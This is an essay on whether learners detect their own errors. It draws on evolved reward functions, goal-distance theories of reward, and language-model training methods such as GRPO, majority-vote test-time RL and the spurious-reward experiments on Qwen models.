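These examples suggest that Bickhard and Terveen's argument rules out too much. If a standard from outside a learner can't give it errors of its own, then neither the burnt child nor the child whose spelling is corrected detects an error. But the burnt child plainly registers that something has gone wrong, and the child learning to spell will eventually catch her own mistakes. Anyone who accepts this must either give up the argument or find a relevant difference between these children and a chess program whose designer wrote its test for checkmate.

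One possible difference between animals and programs is that evolution has no purposes, so an animal's standard of error doesn't belong to any designer. If this difference matters, a program's errors would more plausibly be its own if its reward function came from a blind search than if an engineer wrote it.

#### Searching for a reward function

Singh and colleagues ran a search of this kind to study how evolution might shape rewards. They distinguished an agent's fitness, which measures how well its whole life went, from its reward, which drives its learning from moment to moment. The agent never receives its fitness. The best reward function is the one that leads agents to the highest average fitness over a range of environments, and it may be quite different from the fitness measure.

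In the first experiment, each agent lived for 75,000 steps on a six-by-six grid with food in one corner and water in another. Eating earned it one point of fitness each time. Drinking earned it none, but a thirsty agent couldn't eat, and after a drink the agent had a one-in-ten chance of becoming thirsty again at each step. The food and water were in different corners in different environments, so every agent had to learn its own route.

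The researchers tried 3,240 reward functions, each of which assigned a number to every combination of hunger and thirst. The best one was:

| Agent's condition | Fitness gained | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Hungry and thirsty | 0 | −0.05 |
| Hungry, not thirsty | 0 | −0.01 |
| Not hungry, thirsty | 1 | 1.0 |
| Not hungry, not thirsty | 1 | 0.5 |

A hungry agent gets 0.04 more reward when it isn't thirsty, although its fitness is the same. Every reward function that outperformed the best one based only on fitness included a penalty for thirst. The penalty had to be about the right size, because some reward functions made relief from thirst so attractive that the agents didn't eat often enough.

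These agents used a form of temporal-difference learning, so they could detect that a walk to the water had turned out worse than they predicted. But they measured this against the reward function they started with. They could not detect a reward function that served their fitness badly, because fitness never entered their calculations.

The second experiment shows this limitation more clearly. Food was available only in closed boxes, and in one version it appeared only in the second half of a 20,000-step life. The best of more than 54,000 reward functions gave hungry agents more reward for opening a box, so they practised on empty boxes for 10,000 steps and were ready when the food arrived. If it had never arrived, they would still have been rewarded for opening boxes, and their predictions of reward could have been perfectly accurate while their fitness stayed at zero.

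Animals can be in a similar position. Juechems and Summerfield's *Where does value come from?* mentions that hungry animals will drink water sweetened with saccharin, which has no nutritional value. Evolution supplied the standard by which the sweet taste counts as success, and the animal cannot tell from the taste alone that it has gained no nourishment.

Singh and colleagues wrote the fitness measure themselves and picked the reward function that scored highest. *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action* (2024) describes a simulation in which the researchers designed the world but didn't rank or pick the reward functions. Each agent inherits its parent's reward function with mutations, learns during its life, and dies of old age or hunger. If hunger is an animal's own standard just because nobody chose it, these agents' rewards are their own standards too. Anyone who rejects that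 conclusion needs a different account of what makes a standard an animal's own.

#### What keeps an organism going

Bickhard's theory that functions arise from what a system does to keep itself going offers such an account. *Inter- and En- activism* (Bickhard, 2016) adds that a system's history has no bearing on whether it has these functions now. Evolution then explains how animals came to feel hunger, but not why ignoring hunger is a mistake. *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) uses a similar account to separate organisms from programs, arguing that organisms set their own goals by manufacturing themselves, whereas an algorithm's goals always come from an outside agent. This answers the objection about hunger. But if history is irrelevant to an animal's norms, then a standard's external origin can't disqualify a machine, and the objection to tutors has to rest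 on the machine having nothing at stake. The account also covers only some of the mistakes people detect, since survival doesn't depend on, for example, spelling "their" correctly.

#### A pupil who no longer needs the teacher

In spelling and arithmetic, a pupil can learn to apply the teacher's standard unaided. A child who writes 91 ÷ 7 = 12 may at first find out that this is wrong only from a cross in the margin. Once she has learned to check her answer by multiplying 12 by 7, she gets 84 instead of 91 and knows she has made a mistake before anyone marks her work.

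She can also use this check on the teacher's answers. If the answer key gives 12 because of a misprint, she can find the error by multiplying. Her standard still came from the teacher, but she no longer depends on the teacher's verdicts to apply it.

This reply explains why a taught child can detect errors, but it doesn't support the claim that the standard must come from the learner. If a machine had acquired an equally independent check, it would have as good a claim as the child to detect its own errors, at least in arithmetic.

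### Reward as distance from a goal

Juechems and Summerfield explain how an animal could hold such a standard internally, wherever it came from. They start with the "reward paradox." A program learning a video game receives points through a dedicated channel, but an animal receives no points from its environment. The taste of an apple is an observation like any other, so the animal itself has to work out how good that taste is.

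They propose that the brain represents both the animal's current state and the states it seeks, called setpoints. Reward is then the progress the animal makes toward its setpoints:

reward = distance before − distance after

Suppose an animal is 3 units short of food and 4 units short of water. If the two needs count as perpendicular directions, its distance from its setpoints is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Drinking 4 units of water would reduce the distance to 3, for a reward of 2. Eating 3 units of food instead would reduce it to 4, for a reward of 1. An animal that needed only food would get no reward from the same drink, because it would be no closer to its setpoints.

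On this account, both the comparison and the standard are inside the animal, as they were in the cart that stored its charging point as a target. But an animal's distance from a setpoint is a failure to reach a goal, not a falsehood, since a thirsty animal doesn't have to misrepresent the world. It could misrepresent its own thirst, though, and Juechems and Summerfield suggest that animals can be uncertain about their internal states and have to learn how events in the world affect those states.

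They think it is safe to assume that setpoints for food and water are innate, but the desire to climb a mountain or become a lawyer is harder to explain. They can't say that people choose such goals for the reward, because they define reward by distance from a goal. They suggest that people adopt more complex goals as a means of meeting simple needs, and also get goals from friends, associates and advertising. But they admit that they don't know how people arrive at their goals, and think the process is partly arbitrary.

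They also accept that their theory doesn't cover all behaviour. Animals go on eating after an experimenter has put food directly into their stomachs, and people take another bite of dessert when they are full. But if the theory is right about even some human goals, it directly answers the objection about teachers. A student who wants to be a lawyer because her parents suggested it can fail an entrance exam and notice how far she is from her goal. The failure is hers even though her parents supplied the goal, and she can recognise it without their help.

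### Who computes what when a language model learns from rewards

In current training of language models, separate programs hold the standard, estimate what to expect and make the comparison.

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward model resembles the pupil in that it learns a standard from raters' preferences and then applies it to responses the raters have never seen. But it is a different network from the one that wrote the response. For mathematics and programming, training often uses a simple program instead of a reward model to check the final answer against a key or run the code to see whether it works.

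A score means little without something to compare it with. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used method, makes this comparison using a critic, called a value network, that predicts the score a partly written response will earn.

Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without the value network. The language model answers the same question several times, and the harness compares each answer's reward with the rewards of the others:

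group-relative score = (reward − group's mean reward) ÷ standard deviation

The standard deviation measures how spread out the rewards are. Suppose the correct answer to a question is 9 and the model's four answers are 7, 7, 7 and 9. An answer key gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 1. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each 7 scores −0.58 and the 9 scores 1.73. The harness then makes the tokens that led to 9 more likely and the tokens that led to 7 less likely. If the model had answered 7 all four times, every reward would have equalled the mean, so every score would have been 0 and the model would have learned nothing from the question, even though all four answers were wrong.

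| Task | PPO with a reward model | GRPO with an answer key |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring the answer | Reward model | Checking program |
| Estimating what score to expect | Value network | Harness, from the other answers |
| Subtracting one from the other | Harness | Harness |
| Changing the language model's weights | Harness | Harness |

Engineers can also combine GRPO with a reward model. In each arrangement, the language model only writes the answers.

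### Rewarding a model for agreeing with itself

These methods all take their standard from people's preferences or a list of correct answers. Since 2025, researchers have also trained language models with rewards derived from the models' own outputs. If a learner detects errors only when it supplies the standard itself, models trained this way should be the strongest examples of error detection by a learner.

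In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had a model produce 64 answers to each question, and the harness used a majority vote to estimate the correct one. Answers that matched the most common answer received a reward of 1, and the rest received 0. The model trained on the questions in each test, but without the correct answers.

A Qwen model with 7 billion parameters raised its accuracy on AIME 2024, a set of 30 hard competition problems, from 12.9 to 40.2 per cent. Its average over four tests rose from 31.1 to 54.9 per cent, though it got slightly worse at graduate-level science questions. On MATH-500, it improved almost as much as it did when trained on the correct answers. A smaller Qwen model finished more than 20 percentage points above its initial majority-vote accuracy, so training did more than teach it to repeat its original majority answers.

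#### When the majority is wrong

Majority voting gives the wrong result in the example of 7, 7, 7 and 9. The rewards are 1, 1, 1 and 0, and the group-relative scores are about 0.58, 0.58, 0.58 and −1.73. The answer key gives the same scores with the signs reversed, so training on the majority vote makes 9, the only correct answer, less likely.

Suppose the model gives 7 a probability of 0.75 and 9 a probability of 0.25. If the harness applies the actor update rule described earlier, averages the result over the four answers and uses a step size of 1, the probability of 9 falls to 0.12. If the harness had used the answer key instead of the majority vote, that probability would have risen to 0.44. The majority update also makes the next vote more likely to favour 7.

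Other researchers describe the same problem. In an example from *Free Energy-Driven Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Advantage Shaping for Unsupervised Reasoning* (2026), the correct answer, 13, gets no reward because most of the answers are 4. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how a popular false answer can gain a larger share of the vote in each round.

If the correct answer had been 7, the model's four answers would have earned the same rewards. The rewards depend only on the answers, just as the one-weight network's output depended only on its input and weight, so we can't tell from the vote whether the majority is right.

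More votes don't solve the problem. Suppose a model gives the right answer to a question 60 per cent of the time and the same wrong answer otherwise. The majority answer among 5 attempts is right about 68 per cent of the time, and among 63 attempts about 95 per cent. But if the model gives the right answer only 40 per cent of the time, these figures fall to 32 and 5 per cent, so adding votes makes the majority more likely to be wrong.

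Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two causes of false majorities. Some come from sampling too few answers, which training can allow for. Others occur because a false answer is the model's most likely one, and the paper describes these as generally unidentifiable without external supervision. The method therefore only tries to limit the harm from small samples. Unlike random label errors, which usually leave the true answer ahead, a majority vote repeats the model's most common mistake.

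#### Why false votes did less damage than expected

Zuo and colleagues found that, at the start of training on AIME 2024, the majority answer was right for only 37 per cent of the questions, yet 92 per cent of the rewards were correct. They explain this by what they call a "Lucky Hit". The model's wrong answers were so varied that, even when the majority answer was wrong, most of them didn't match it and correctly received a reward of 0. On average, the most common answer made up only 16.6 per cent of the model's answers.

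For example, suppose the correct answer is again 9, and a model answers 7 twice and 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8 and 9 once each. The most common answer is 7, and seven of the wrong answers correctly earn 0. So 7 of the 10 rewards are correct, compared with none in the group of 7, 7, 7 and 9.

But a high proportion of correct rewards can be misleading. In the group of ten, each 7 has a group-relative score of 2, and every other answer, including the 9, has a score of −0.5. On this question, the update favours only a false answer, 7, and treats the true answer, 9, the same as the other false ones. So the 92 per cent doesn't by itself explain how the model improved.

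Some of the improvement presumably came from questions on which the majority was right. Training can also spread useful habits from one question to another, and Zuo and colleagues found that training on one test raised scores on others. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (2026) reports that even incorrect majority votes can improve reasoning. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) looks for an explanation by examining whether the mistakes in the votes across a whole batch of questions push the weights in a shared direction. Mistakes that push in unrelated directions can largely cancel out. The paper says it is still unsettled when label-free training works.

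The improvement may also not last. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* finds that rewards from a model's own outputs make the answers it already tended to give more likely, and that performance improves at first and then collapses. According to *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026), the collapse comes from how training on one problem affects others, and it gets worse with larger training sets.

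#### Confidence and better votes

Some methods reward a model's confidence instead of agreement between its answers. Intuitor (2025) measures how far the model's probabilities for each next token are from an even spread, and averages this over the response. With only two possible tokens, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 score about 0.51, while an even split scores 0. The score doesn't depend on which token is right, so a model that gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.9 as the capital of Australia gets the same reward as one that gives "Canberra" 0.9.

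Other researchers have tried to improve the vote. *What If Consensus Lies?* (2026) accepts a majority answer only if it meets strict criteria, and uses the votes to rule out unlikely answers. *Dual Consensus* (2026) replaces the single vote with a two-stage vote, without using any other model. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that voting discards what could be learned from minority answers, since the majority may reflect a systematic bias. These changes may help when the model is undecided or sometimes reaches the correct answer by reasoning. They can't expose a mistake that the model makes consistently, because every vote then contains the same mistake.

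*Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* instead checks the answers with an outside tool, which can correct a popular false answer. If a calculator returned 9 for the earlier question, three votes for 7 would no longer be enough to decide the answer.

For detecting errors, a check's independence from the answer matters more than whether the learner supplied it. Like the calculator, the pupil's multiplication can reveal a wrong answer because it reaches the result in a different way, even though her teacher gave her the method. A majority vote among the model's own answers can't reveal a mistake that most of them share.

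### Random rewards that improved mathematics scores

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, trained models with rewards that had little or no connection to the truth. They used GRPO on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the model that had improved so much with majority voting. Before training, it answered 49.4 per cent of MATH-500 problems correctly.

| What earned a reward | Improvement on MATH-500, in percentage points |
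|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The most common of 64 answers the model gave before training | 27.1 |
| A common but wrong answer | 24.1 |
| A coin toss, whatever the answer | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the required box | 13.8 |

The results didn't carry over to most other kinds of model. Llama and OLMo models improved little or got worse with the random and wrong-answer rewards. On AIME 2025, whose problems postdate the models' training data, correct rewards had a clear advantage even for Qwen, and the other rewards changed its accuracy by between −0.4 and 4.5 points. Shao and colleagues also tried TTRL on ten models, and it worked consistently for Qwen but often failed elsewhere.

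On average, the scores in the coin-toss experiment favour neither right nor wrong answers. GRPO compares each reward with the group's mean, so about as many answers have negative scores as positive ones. If most of the rewarded answers happened to be right, most of the penalised answers were right too, so the rewarded answers being mostly right doesn't explain the result.

#### Explanations from the model's habits

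Shao and colleagues traced much of the improvement to something Qwen2.5-Math-7B already did. Before training with random rewards, it wrote Python code as part of its reasoning in 65 per cent of its responses, though it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output. These responses were right much more often than the others. After the training, the model wrote code in more than 90 per cent of its responses. The researchers got much of the same benefit without training by making each response begin with "Let's solve this using Python", which raised accuracy from 49.4 to 64.4 per cent.

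They argue that random rewards strengthened this habit through clipping, a feature of GRPO. The harness often makes several updates from one batch of responses, and clipping limits how far these updates push each token's probability. If the limit is 20 per cent, training stops pushing up a token with a probability of 0.1 once it reaches 0.12. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limit would be 1.08, which it can never reach. Clipping therefore restrains increases in the probability of rare tokens more than common ones, which can favour whatever the model already tends to do.

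When Shao and colleagues removed clipping, training with random rewards no longer produced the same steady rise in code and accuracy, and the results varied widely from run to run. But *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipping under random rewards mainly changes how varied the model's outputs are and doesn't let the model use any information in the rewards.

*Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) points to information in the prompts. In the study, an OLMo model received sequences of random tokens and random rewards. The results differed sharply depending on whether the tokens came with an instruction to solve a maths problem. The reward carried no information about correctness in either case, but the instruction could still elicit useful behaviour, which some of the random updates then reinforced.

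#### Explanations from the tests

In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) suspected that Qwen had seen the test problems before. They gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60 per cent of each problem in MATH-500 and let it continue. It completed 54.6 per cent of the problems word for word, and gave the right final answer to 53.6 per cent of them without seeing the whole question. The figures for Llama 3.1 8B were 3.8 and 2.4 per cent. On a test from May 2025, Qwen's completion rate was zero.

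The researchers then generated new arithmetic problems that neither model could have seen. On these problems, only correct rewards improved Qwen steadily. Random rewards made training unstable, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model's ability. The researchers conclude that spurious rewards had helped Qwen retrieve memorised answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes a similar explanation and looks for the retrieval process inside the network.

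Some of the improvement may also reflect a low starting score. Wu and colleagues found that Qwen's base models did much worse with the official chat format than without it, so training that only adapted a model to the format would appear to improve its reasoning. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu similarly argue that a trained model should at least beat the original model with better prompting, which requires no further training.

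In the February 2026 revision of their paper, Shao and colleagues say that random rewards can produce large gains on Qwen without "genuine capability improvements". *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reviews the competing explanations and considers the question open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping. It adds that a test released before the model can make any reward look useful.

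#### Useful updates and detected errors

Under each explanation, the coin carried no information about whether an answer was right. If every useful update counted as a detected error, tossing the coin would count as a way of detecting errors in mathematics. The wrong-answer rewards are an even clearer case, because they systematically rewarded mistakes and still improved the model's score. Shao and colleagues suggest that many of these wrong answers came from mostly correct reasoning, and that the model could earn the reward only by stating a usable final answer.

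A signal registers an error only if it depends in some way on whether the answer is wrong. An answer key meets this condition directly. A majority vote meets it only to the extent that the model's common answers tend to be right, and the coin toss doesn't meet it. We can't tell these signals apart by a higher score after training, at least on tests where better formatting, familiar habits or memory can raise the score. Wu and colleagues' new arithmetic problems come closer to separating them, because the connection between reward and truth affected the results on those problems.

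This also affects the historical account of function, which holds that a feature has a function if training preserved it because of its effects. When Qwen was trained with random rewards, it wrote code more often, even though no reward depended on the code or the resulting answer. The increase in that experiment is therefore not evidence that training selected the habit for producing correct answers.
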